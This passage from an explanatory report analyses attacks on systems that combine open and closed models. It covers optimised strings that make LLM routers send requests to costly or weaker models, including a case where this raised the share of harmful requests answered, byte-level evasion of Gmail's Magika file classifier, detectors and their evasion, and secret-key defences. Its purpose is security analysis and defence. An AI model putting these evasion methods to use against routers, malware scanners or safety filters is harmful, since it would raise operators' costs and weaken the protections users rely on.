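| Agents choose who goes next | 42.4% | 61.2% |

The last row averages the published results for the individual models. The attacker didn't use the open models' weights here either, so the gap reflects how readily the models follow planted instructions. The open models were also fairly small, mostly between 8 and 32 billion parameters, which may explain much of the difference. The layout mattered about as much as the kind of model. With closed models, switching from a central planner to a fixed order more than doubled the success rate.

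*TAMAS* ran every team on a single model and included no single-agent baseline. To measure the effect of mixing models, researchers would have to keep the team's layout fixed, replace one closed agent with an open one, and attack the new team both with and without that agent's weights. The difference between the two success rates would show how much the copy helps the attacker. Comparing only the mixed team with the all-closed team would not show this, because the open model might be easier to fool even without access to its weights.

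## What changes when an open router decides which model answers?

With a router, each request goes to either the open or the closed model instead of passing through both. Suppose the company in the invoice example handles routine invoices with an open-weight language model on its own server, and pays for an API-only model only when an invoice looks difficult. The router, a small classifier, computes a score S(x) for each request x, which estimates how much the request needs the better model. It then applies the rule

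$$R(x) = \begin{cases} \text{cheap model} & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \\ \text{costly model} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The company scores a sample of typical requests, then sets the threshold τ so that the share it can afford goes to the costly model. Good routing can save a lot of money. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), the best router in RouteLLM, a set of open routers, closed half the quality gap between the open model Mixtral and GPT-4 while sending 13% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 49% for random routing.

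If an attacker only wants to change the router's choice, success doesn't depend on q, the chance that the closed model acts on altered input. Even if the closed model answers exactly as its owner intended, the company still pays for an answer it didn't need.

### What the attack does to the bill

If the company handles N requests and sends a share s of them to the costly model, its bill is

$$C = N\big[(1-s)\,c_{\text{cheap}} + s\,c_{\text{costly}}\big]$$

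where the two c's are the costs per request. At the prices used earlier, one invoice query costs $0.02 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Assume that the open model costs $0.00025 per query to run, the same as renting GPT-6 Luna. With 100,000 requests a month and s = 20%, the company pays $420. If every request went to the costly model, it would pay $2,000.

For a fixed number of requests, the bill can't grow by more than a factor of 1/s, which is five here. The companies that save the most by routing therefore face the largest possible increase.

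An attacker usually controls only some of the requests. Let f be that share, and let u be the *upgrade rate*, the share of requests meant for the cheap model that the attacker's text moves to the costly one. The costly model's new share is

$$s' = s + f\,u\,(1-s)$$

### Attacks on four open routers

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) measured upgrade rates for the four RouteLLM routers, each set to send about half of the requests to the stronger model. The first router compares each request with past ones. The second uses matrix factorisation to score how well a request's vector matches each model's vector. The third is a BERT classifier, and the fourth is a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to rate difficulty. The tests used open-ended questions (MT-Bench), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and school maths problems (GSM8K).

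The attack puts a string c of ten tokens, usually nonsense, in front of the request. The search looks for

$$\max_c \; S(c)$$

by swapping one token at a time and keeping the version with the highest score. It scores the string by itself, so the attacker can reuse one string for every request. The search needs the router's scores but no gradients, and took between 6 and 31 minutes on one graphics processor. Even a downloaded router may not be fully open, though. The one that compares requests relies on an embedding model from OpenAI's API, so an outsider has to pay for that part.

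The table applies the average upgrade rates to the invoice company, for an attacker who controls 10% of its requests.

| String in front of the request | Upgrade rate | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $420 |
| Ten random tokens | about 45% | $491 |
| Optimised on a different router | 70% | $531 |
| Optimised on the router in use | 94% | $569 |

An attacker with a copy of the router can therefore do $38 more damage a month than one with a surrogate, and $78 more than one using random tokens. The real increases would probably be smaller, because a company that sends only 20% of requests to the costly model needs a higher threshold than the tested routers had.

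Longer strings partly make up for not having a copy of the router. With 50 tokens, the upgrade rate rose to 84% for strings built on a different router and 98% for strings built on a copy of the router in use, so the advantage of having the copy fell from 24 points to 14. But transfer was uneven, ranging from 16% to 82% on the multiple-choice questions depending on the pair of routers. All four routers were trained on the same human preference data, so a company's private router may resemble them less than they resemble one another.

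Simply telling the router to treat a request as complex rarely worked, because the router classifies the text rather than following instructions in it. With each of the four instructions that Shafran and colleagues tried on maths problems, the matrix-factorisation router sent the weaker model every problem that would otherwise have gone to the stronger one.

### Commercial routers

The researchers then tried 40 of their strings on commercial routing services, using the open-ended questions. These services were mixed systems, with GPT-4o as an expensive option and an open model as the cheap one, but their routers were closed.

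On Unify, the strings sent GPT-4o between 79% and 91% of the requests that would have gone to a cheaper model, which multiplied the total cost by about 1.7. The cost could at most have about doubled, because Unify was already sending 49% of requests to GPT-4o.

OpenRouter had been sending 96% of requests to Llama-3-70B. Nine of the 40 strings moved every request to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25, and the other 31 had no effect. The headline increase of more than eight times applies only to those nine, and the average increase over all 40 is a factor of about 2.6. An attacker who could tell which model had answered would keep the nine and discard the rest.

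NotDiamond resisted much better. It already sent 82% of requests to GPT-4o, and the strings moved only 15% to 21% of the remainder while pushing a few requests the other way. GPT-4o's total share rose by only about two percentage points, so the bill would hardly change. The router comparison *RouterArena* (2025) ranked NotDiamond twelfth because it often picks expensive models. That tendency doesn't fully explain its resistance, though. When Shafran and colleagues paired Mixtral with o1-mini, NotDiamond sent only 54% of requests to the stronger model, and the upgrade rate was still just 13% to 16%.

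These tests didn't include random strings, so it isn't clear how much the optimisation contributed. On one of the open routers, random tokens alone had moved 97% of the same kind of question.

*Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of surrogate routers to imitate a hidden one. The paper reports that this attack sends significantly more requests to expensive models on both open and commercial systems.

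### Worse answers and less robust models

An attacker can also try to push requests towards the cheap model. The user then gets a worse answer, or a harmful request reaches a model that is more likely to comply. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both harms, as well as higher costs, on the same four open routers. The stronger model was GPT-4o and the weaker one was a local copy of Mixtral, so this is the most direct test of an open router in a mixed system.

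If the added string affects only the router's choice, the system's accuracy should be a weighted average of the two models' accuracies:

$$A = s\,A_{\text{strong}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{weak}}$$

On the maths problems, GPT-4o alone got 58% right and Mixtral 14%. The table compares the formula with the measured results for the matrix-factorisation router.

| Attack | Share sent to GPT-4o | Accuracy from the formula | Measured accuracy |
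|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| Push towards GPT-4o | 99.6% | 57.8% | 57.6% |
| Push towards Mixtral | 2.6% | 15.1% | 15.1% |

The close match suggests that the strings had almost no effect on the models themselves. Shafran and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-4 and Mixtral. Their attack raised accuracy on maths problems from 62–68% to 85–90%, and the models very rarely refused because of the odd text.

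The first row of the table also shows that the routers did little useful sorting on these problems, even without an attack. The four routers got between 33% and 38% right, while a coin flip would get about 36%. The formula for s = 50% also applies to a coin flip, because it assumes that the choice of model is unrelated to difficulty. With 100 problems, the standard error is nearly five points, so the results could hide a small benefit.

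Moving requests from the stronger model to the weaker one is harder than the reverse. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, strings optimised on the target router moved an average of 39% of the stronger model's requests to the weaker model across routers and question sets, compared with 94% from weaker to stronger. On the Llama-based router, the attempt to move requests to the weaker model backfired, sending 21% to 55% of the weaker model's requests to the stronger one and only 1% to 5% of the stronger model's requests to the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues attribute such reversals to strange text making a request look more complex.

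Attacking the router can also make harmful requests more likely to succeed. On the matrix-factorisation router, the attack sent nearly all harmful requests to Mixtral, and the share that received a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%. On the Llama-based router, where the same attack failed to move requests to Mixtral, the share stayed at about 40%. A system with a router refuses harmful requests only as reliably as the model that answers them, so a company that tests its safeguards only on the more expensive model may miss this weakness.

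### Routers that sort by subject

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) found a likely reason for the poor sorting. They gave three of the RouteLLM routers very easy requests that a small model could answer as well as a large one. They also tested two routers in Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. One chooses between two Llama models and the other between two Claude models. The table shows how often each router picked the stronger model.

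| Requests | Three open routers | Amazon, Llama models | Amazon, Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple programming | 92–100% | 32% | 30% |
| Easy LeetCode problems | 99.8–100% | 24% | 7% |
| One-step arithmetic | 98–100% | 70% | 64% |
| Translation | 94–100% | 65% | 80% |
| Writing (MT-Bench) | 20–55% | 75% | 70% |

The open routers evidently respond to a request's subject more than to its difficulty. Adding keywords from maths or programming to requests on other subjects flipped the decision 98% of the time on average. Kassem and colleagues conclude that Amazon's routers have the same limitations. The figures support this for arithmetic but not for programming, where Amazon's routers mostly chose the weaker model.

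The keyword result means that someone can run up costs on one of these open routers without downloading a copy, either by adding a few technical words or by asking easy programming questions.

### Detecting the added text

As with planted passages, a perplexity filter easily spots nonsense strings. For one router, it caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. Shafran and colleagues then changed the search to favour strings with ordinary perplexity. The same filter caught none of the altered requests in their example, and the average upgrade rate fell only from 94% to 81%.

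Zhang and colleagues built a detector, also called RerouteGuard, that compares each new request with four normal ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. It detected 99% to 100% of altered requests and took 0.009 seconds per request. The test strings were not in the detector's training data, but they came from the same three attack methods as its training examples, so these rates may not hold for a new method.

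The paper reports an average false alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. The detector was right on 96% of difficult but legitimate requests. At a 4% error rate, the invoice company would block up to 4,000 legitimate requests out of 100,000 a month, and difficult requests are the reason it pays for the better model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the detector. Those who could see only its output never succeeded, but those who had its parameters still rerouted 26% to 32% of requests. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the published objective the attacker with output access checks the string by itself, while the deployed detector receives it together with the request. A more careful attacker would optimise against the combination.

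The company could send a suspicious request to the cheap model instead of blocking it. This would stop attacks meant to raise the company's bill and would harm honest users less than blocking. But anyone who wants the cheap model could then get it by making their requests look suspicious.

Another defence is to monitor how often each user's requests reach the stronger, more expensive model and raise the threshold for users with an unusually high share. Shafran and colleagues point out that attackers can get around this by opening new accounts, and that some honest users have a high share because they ask harder questions. A badly set threshold can also look like an attack. When the researchers set the threshold using general chat requests, the routers sent about 98% of the multiple-choice and maths questions to the stronger model with no attacker involved. A fixed monthly spending limit would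 contain the expense from both attacks and badly set thresholds, but answers would get worse once the company reached it.

### Which products use an open router?

Products in 2026 use open, proprietary and built-in routers. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing routers, cites vLLM's Semantic Router, which its developers publish on GitHub, and the model router in Microsoft Foundry, part of Microsoft's cloud service. It also cites OpenAI's description of GPT-5, which had a built-in router. Gmail uses a published model to route attachments by file type. None of the studies in this section gives the share of products that use each kind of router.

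An open router that chooses between open and closed models is most likely to be found where a company assembles its own system. GPT-5's router chooses among OpenAI's own models. Of the two Amazon routers that Kassem and colleagues tested, one offers only open models and the other only closed ones, so none of these three routers creates a mixed system. Proprietary routers aren't necessarily more robust than open ones. In *RouterArena*'s comparison, Microsoft's Azure router came first overall but ninth for robustness.

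A system can also work without a separate router. In a *cascade*, the cheaper model answers first, and the system passes the request to a more expensive one if that answer seems unreliable. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies how attackers can manipulate this decision when the models accept images. If the cheaper model is open, an attacker can compute offline which inputs lower its confidence, even if the rest of the system is private.

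### Who would gain?

Users on a flat fee have the clearest motive to make the router choose the expensive model. If a user pays $20 a month and makes 3,000 requests, sending them all to a model that costs $0.02 per request would give the user $60 worth of answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) also describes a paying customer who wants the best model's answers at the small model's price. The gain for one person is modest, but someone could build a business by reselling access through many accounts. Charging by the model used would remove the incentive.

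A competitor who wanted to add $10,000 to a rival's bill would need about 500,000 requests at $0.02 each. The main difficulty would be opening enough accounts to send them, and a copy of the router wouldn't help with that. *Smart Model Routing* also describes a slower attack on routers that learn from their own traffic, in which an attacker sends chosen requests so that the next version of the router makes worse decisions. That could serve a competitor better than a single large bill, but it also requires a lot of traffic.

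Third parties rarely control what other people ask. For attacks on cost and answer quality, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts a user's requests and adds the string in transit. An attacker with that access could rewrite the whole request, so it would be odd to use it only to change which model answers.

The invoice supplier has a more realistic opportunity, because the router may read the text of the invoice. The supplier gains nothing from a higher bill but might gain from a more gullible model. In the web-agent tests, GPT-4o acted on about 34% of false captions and GPT-4V on about 73%. Suppose that the costly and cheap models in the invoice assistant differed by as much, and that added text moved 39% of invoices from the costly model to the cheap one. The supplier's chance of success, once the reader had produced the false total, would rise from 34% to

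$$0.39 \times 0.73 + 0.61 \times 0.34 \approx 0.49$$

Shafran and colleagues leave such indirect attacks to future work, so this is only an illustration. A copy of the router would be more useful to the supplier than to the subscriber or the competitor, who can try different strings on the real system. The supplier gets one attempt and would want to check the invoice's score on the copy first, although they couldn't learn the company's threshold from it.

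## How much protection does keeping part of the system secret give?

If the company in the invoice example retrained its text reader before using it, the supplier's downloaded copy would no longer match the one in the product. Retraining a router or an embedding model would have the same effect. The best measurements of how much this helps come from Gmail, which scans attachments for malicious software (malware).

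Gmail first checks each attachment against fast rules for known malware. If no rule matches, file-type detectors, including a small neural network called Magika, decide which specialised scanner should examine the file. Google had published Magika but not the scanners, so the system has an open router in front of closed components. Neither Magika nor any of the scanners is a foundation model, meaning a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

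### The attack on Gmail's file router

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind studied this system in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). They sent test files through Gmail, saw that its router behaved like the published Magika, and report that the two had exactly the same parameters. An attacker could therefore download a perfect copy of the router.

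Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers tested it on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types it recognised. When they used the weights to choose which bytes to change, changing five was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files.

Many of those altered files would no longer have opened. A second test, on seven common formats, required the files to stay valid and keep working. Reaching 90% then took up to 13 changed bytes, and with more changes the attack succeeded on every format.

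These figures are for Magika alone. The paper's summary mentions the 90% in the same sentence as sending malware through Gmail, so readers could think that 90% of malicious files got through Gmail. The evidence for Gmail as a whole is one demonstration. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

That demonstration had several restrictions. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, and they had to get it past conventional file-type detection. They removed the .pdf extension because Gmail seems to send anything with that extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. Ubuntu 22 could open the file without its extension, but on some other systems the recipient might have to add the extension first. They give no result for the same file with its extension removed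 but its bytes unchanged, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from fooling Magika.

### What each secret was worth

Google could have kept publishing Magika while running a different version in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways the two versions could differ. They assumed an attacker who knows Magika's design and training code, has similar training data, and can train surrogate models.

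The simplest change is to retrain the same design from a different *seed*, the number that sets the random starting point. The new model does the same job with different weights. Attacks that changed ten bytes and were built on one such model worked on another 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target's own weights.

Keeping part of the system secret lowers attackers' success rate, but they can recover much of the loss by training several surrogate models and looking for changes that fool all of them. As the number of surrogates grew, the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

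| What Google keeps secret | Attacker with one surrogate | Attacker with many surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% at ten bytes | Not needed |
| The weights (different seed) | 35% at ten bytes | Close to a direct attack |
| The weights and the architecture | Notably lower than with the same architecture | Improves, but without a guarantee of success |
| The weights and which bytes the model reads | Significantly lower | Above 90% with up to 4,096 surrogates |

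In the last row, the private model reads the same number of bytes as the public one, but from positions shifted by up to a few hundred bytes. An attacker who can send files to the system can narrow down these positions by shifting the content of test files and watching how the classification changes. The attacker then needs fewer surrogates. Similarly, Sitawarin and colleagues found that a few dozen queries were often enough to identify a hidden step that resizes images.

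The researchers also tried *similarity unpairing*, which changes the published model instead of the private one. It fine-tunes the public model to minimise

$$\text{error}(f_{\text{public}}) + \lambda \cdot \cos\big(g_{\text{public}}(x),\, g_{\text{private}}(x)\big)$$

where each g is a model's gradient with respect to the input x, and λ sets how much the second term counts. In words: keep the public model accurate, but make its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. This weakened attacks built on the public model alone. An attacker who trained more models in the same way recovered most of the loss.

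Adversarial training, which the developers of hardened image encoders also use, reduced accuracy too much. Accuracy on normal files dropped from 99% to 97% when the training covered 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. When an attacker changed more bytes than the training covered, attacks again succeeded almost every time.

### A secret key in front of the classifier

Google's deployed defence scrambles the bytes before the classifier reads them. It splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and uses a secret key to apply one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block. Google trains the private classifier on blocks scrambled with that key.

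An attacker can build a surrogate with their own key, but changing a byte will then produce different scrambled values in the surrogate than in Gmail. A change that pushes the surrogate towards the wrong answer therefore has a mostly unrelated effect on the real classifier.

Full encryption would make the blocks look random, so the classifier could learn nothing from them. AES normally uses at least ten rounds. After one full round, a changed byte affects four of the 16 bytes in its block, and after two rounds it affects all of them. The classifier's accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added rounds. They also encrypted each block separately, so the same 16 bytes always gave the same result and the classifier could still learn common patterns. Another standard mode, which makes each block depend on the one before it, lowered accuracy more.

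A key is also harder to guess than a set of byte positions. Positions a few bytes apart select almost the same data, so a few thousand surrogates can cover the likely range. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, which allows

$$2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

different keys.

The attack succeeded 20% of the time when it used 512 surrogates, each with its own key and seed, and changed 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

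This is a large improvement with only a small downside, but the 20% figure needs some qualification. The researchers tested the key with only 512 surrogates, compared with up to 4,096 for the hidden byte positions, so the key's test was easier. Attackers can also change more than fifty bytes. Nasr and colleagues point out that malware stays malicious however many harmless bytes the attacker changes, and that most common formats leave room for over 1,000 changes near the start of the file. With enough changes, even random ones fool the defended classifier.

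Malware senders also rarely stop at one file. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one of ten different files would fool Magika is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The files would still have to get past Gmail's other checks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that having the public version gives an attacker no advantage against a defence like theirs. Their transfer tests make this plausible, but a direct test would compare attackers with and without the public version. The defence doesn't stop anyone who obtains the key and the private weights. An attacker who can query the real classifier many times also does better than one who relies on transfer.

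### Four attackers and a layered malware detector

The Gmail tests varied the attacker's knowledge of one component, while *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) varied which components the attacker knew. The team built a detector with three layers, modelled on what antivirus companies disclose about their products. The first layer has 236 *signatures*, rules that match byte patterns found in known malware. The second is a machine-learning model that classifies a program without running it. The third runs the program in an emulator, and a neural network classifies the record of what it did.

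The researchers altered 700 malware samples by adding content that doesn't affect how the programs run. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of several altered versions of a sample evaded the system, much like the union measure in the code-screening tests.

The paper plots the final success rates instead of listing them, but it gives the share of attacks that the signatures stopped in the most robust version of the detector. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the highest possible success rate at each level of attacker knowledge.

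| What the attacker knows | Stopped by signatures | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|
| No component | about 75% | about 25% |
| The signatures | about 25% | about 75% |
| The second layer's model | about 75% | about 25% |
| The signatures and the model | about 25% | about 75% |

Knowing the signatures mattered most because it tripled the ceiling, while knowing only the model's parameters left it unchanged. The parameters can still help with attacks that get past the signatures, and Ponte and colleagues report that more attacks carried over to the complete system as attackers learned more about it.

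The ranking is different in Gmail, where the published weights accounted for most of the effect. The results are still compatible because in each case the most valuable secret was about the component that would otherwise have stopped the attack.

Ponte and colleagues conclude that signatures protect the system well only while the deployed set stays secret. The set may be hard to keep secret, because antivirus products often store signatures on the user's machine. The 236 signatures in the test came from public collections, so only the choice of signatures was secret.

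A component can be completely secret and still add very little protection. None of the four attackers knew anything about the third layer, yet it rarely stopped attacks that got past the second. In the version that was fastest to train, it stopped almost none of them. The third layer had been trained on few examples, and the second layer decided most cases without using it.

The attackers in these tests built their samples offline, without feedback from the whole system. An attacker who can query the complete detector may succeed more often, although each query that reaches the emulator takes several seconds.

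### Should companies publish the weights?

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak and are hard to replace, whereas a key is easy to change.

Collado and Stangl mention this principle in the impact statement of their paper on the cheque reader. They write that readers could take the attack as a reason for "locking down model weights", which would reverse the principle. They don't advocate this interpretation, and their experiment doesn't clearly support it, because the attacker treated the first model as closed and still succeeded on 16 of 20 cheques.

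The Gmail results give some support for secrecy. An attacker with one surrogate did far worse than one with the real weights. The 35% figure may understate how much protection secrecy gives, because the attacker with the surrogate still knew the architecture, the training code and which bytes the model read, all from Google's release.

Nasr and colleagues accept that publishing Magika may have made attacks easier, but argue that open release lets researchers study a real system and develop better defences. Magika's developers had said they looked forward to adversarial examples from the community, and Google fixed the weakness before the paper came out. But Nasr and colleagues worked at Google and had the Gmail team's help. Outsiders could have attacked the published model, but would have found it harder to test the full system safely or get a new defence deployed.

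The fix also removes part of the benefit they claim for openness. Gmail no longer runs the published model, so outsiders can't examine the exact model that protects users. They can still examine the defence, because Nasr and colleagues released its code.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if everything except its key is public. Model weights make a poor key because a similar model is often good enough for an attack, which is why transfer attacks work, whereas a nearly correct encryption key is normally useless. Scrambling the input with a secret key brings the classifier closer to the cryptographic ideal. If the key leaks, Google has to train a new classifier, but that should be affordable, since the researchers trained 512 of them for one experiment.

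Hiding a model's gradients does not make it robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, several of which seemed to work because they made gradients hard to compute. The researchers got around this and broke seven of the nine. Nasr and colleagues are more modest about the Gmail defence, stating openly that it depends on part of the system staying secret.

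Most companies that build mixed systems use weights that someone else has already published, so they don't decide whether those weights are public. The invoice company can't withdraw a text reader that thousands of people have downloaded. It can only change its own copy or hide which reader it uses, though fingerprinting may reveal the reader anyway.

### Do real attackers work like this?

Each of these defences is worthwhile only if someone would otherwise use the attack it guards against. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given low priority to defences against more elaborate attacks.

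They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no evidence of an incident that relied on gradients. They also obtained data from a company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been in use for decades.

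A 2021 contest gave similar results. Teams had to get phishing pages past hidden detectors using as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

This evidence has gaps. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that contributors to the AI Incident Database fill in many of its classification fields inconsistently, so a search could miss relevant cases. Victims may also never learn how an attack worked. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, which would exclude a page optimised until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence. In the last slides of their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

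Newer sources add little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), about systems that detect network intrusions, repeats a claim from earlier work that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists a curated dataset of real incidents as a project to be done. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realise, but this covers all kinds of attack, and practitioners worry more about tampered training data and stolen models than about altered inputs.

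Even documented attacks may not come from criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Some were carried out by academics without malicious intent, as the Gmail demonstration was, and others wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

Practitioners' lack of concern isn't strong evidence of safety either. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites two earlier interview studies. One, of 28 organisations, found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems. The other, of 72 participants, found low awareness of the threats.

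### How often attackers have a copy

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) has the best figures on access, from a survey of 271 people working with AI in industry. Only 7.7% said their model was publicly available. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, which is what a white-box attack needs. Attacks without the model were possible in 34.6%. Query limits were mostly either very low or absent, with 15.6% allowing fewer than 100 queries and about the same share setting no limit. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but gave them no access to the outputs or anything else, which is roughly the invoice supplier's position.

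Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. But the 4.1% probably understates the risk in mixed systems. In the survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, and a company that fine-tunes a public model might well answer that its own model isn't public, although anyone can download the original. The survey also dates from 2023 and left out people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it may not represent current products that combine downloaded models with an API.

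### The reply from the Gmail study

Nasr and colleagues agree that optimised inputs are rarely the easiest way to reach an attacker's goal, but they present Gmail as an exception. Writing malware that evades a specialised scanner takes a lot of skilled work, whereas a few bytes were enough to fool the small classifier in front of it. It is less certain that criminals would find this route easier, because the file also had to get past other checks and arrive without its extension.

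Apruzzese and colleagues also consider an attacker who doesn't compute gradients. Such an attacker could make random changes, run the classifier on each version and keep the best. This is simpler, but it still requires either a copy of the classifier or a great many queries to Gmail. So even if they are right about gradients, a published model can help an attacker who only guesses, because it lets the attacker test unlimited guesses in private. The router attacks by Shafran and colleagues worked this way, using only the routers' scores.

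*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested simple, realistic changes to phishing pages and found that they reduced detectors' performance by only 3% to 10%. The most realistic changes had no effect on some detectors. A small reduction may be enough for a criminal with thousands of pages, but an attacker with a single attempt would have more reason to use a copy of the detector.

It would be even simpler for the supplier to print 9,100 on the invoice and hope that nobody checks. An optimised scan that still shows 1,900 to a human takes far more work, and its main advantage is that the supplier can later blame the company's software. Many suppliers who wanted to cheat would probably choose the false invoice, and keeping the text reader secret would not stop them.

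### From file classifiers to foundation models

The biggest difference between Magika and the models in most of the earlier examples is that Magika costs much less to train. Attackers can make up for not knowing a secret seed by training hundreds or thousands of Magikas. Few could train that many image captioners or large text readers, so most have to use existing open models. Keeping weights secret should therefore protect foundation models more than it protects Magika.

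But training a new reader from scratch would cost the defender just as much, so the invoice company would probably fine-tune the public one, whose weights the supplier can download. Nasr and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on a company's own data, and the nearest results from foundation models vary widely. Zhong and colleagues' planted passages almost never worked against a fine-tuned version of the same embedding model, whereas altered pictures often fool closed models even when the attacker has none of their components. A private fine-tune might therefore protect an embedding model quite well, at least against nonsense passages, but protect an image reader much less.

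The secret-key defence would be hard to adopt in these systems. A text reader pre-trained on ordinary pixels would fail on scrambled ones, so the company would have to train its own and lose the main benefit of using an open model. Nasr and colleagues suspect that their defence works because file types have very different byte patterns, and they don't know whether it would work on harder tasks. A text reader has to distinguish a 1 from a 7, and scrambling could easily destroy the small difference between them.

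Keeping rules secret may protect a system better than keeping weights secret, but there is little evidence for this. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for document search whose first layer uses published detectors with fixed thresholds. An attacker can evade that layer without any optimisation. This resembles what happened when attackers knew the malware signatures.

The closed language model in the invoice assistant is also a different kind of secret from Gmail's scanners, because anyone can rent it and observe how it responds to a false total. Keeping its weights private stops the supplier from computing gradients through it, but the supplier can still test it. Checking invoices against the company's purchase orders offers better protection, because the supplier can't change the orders even if it knows exactly how the software makes the comparison.
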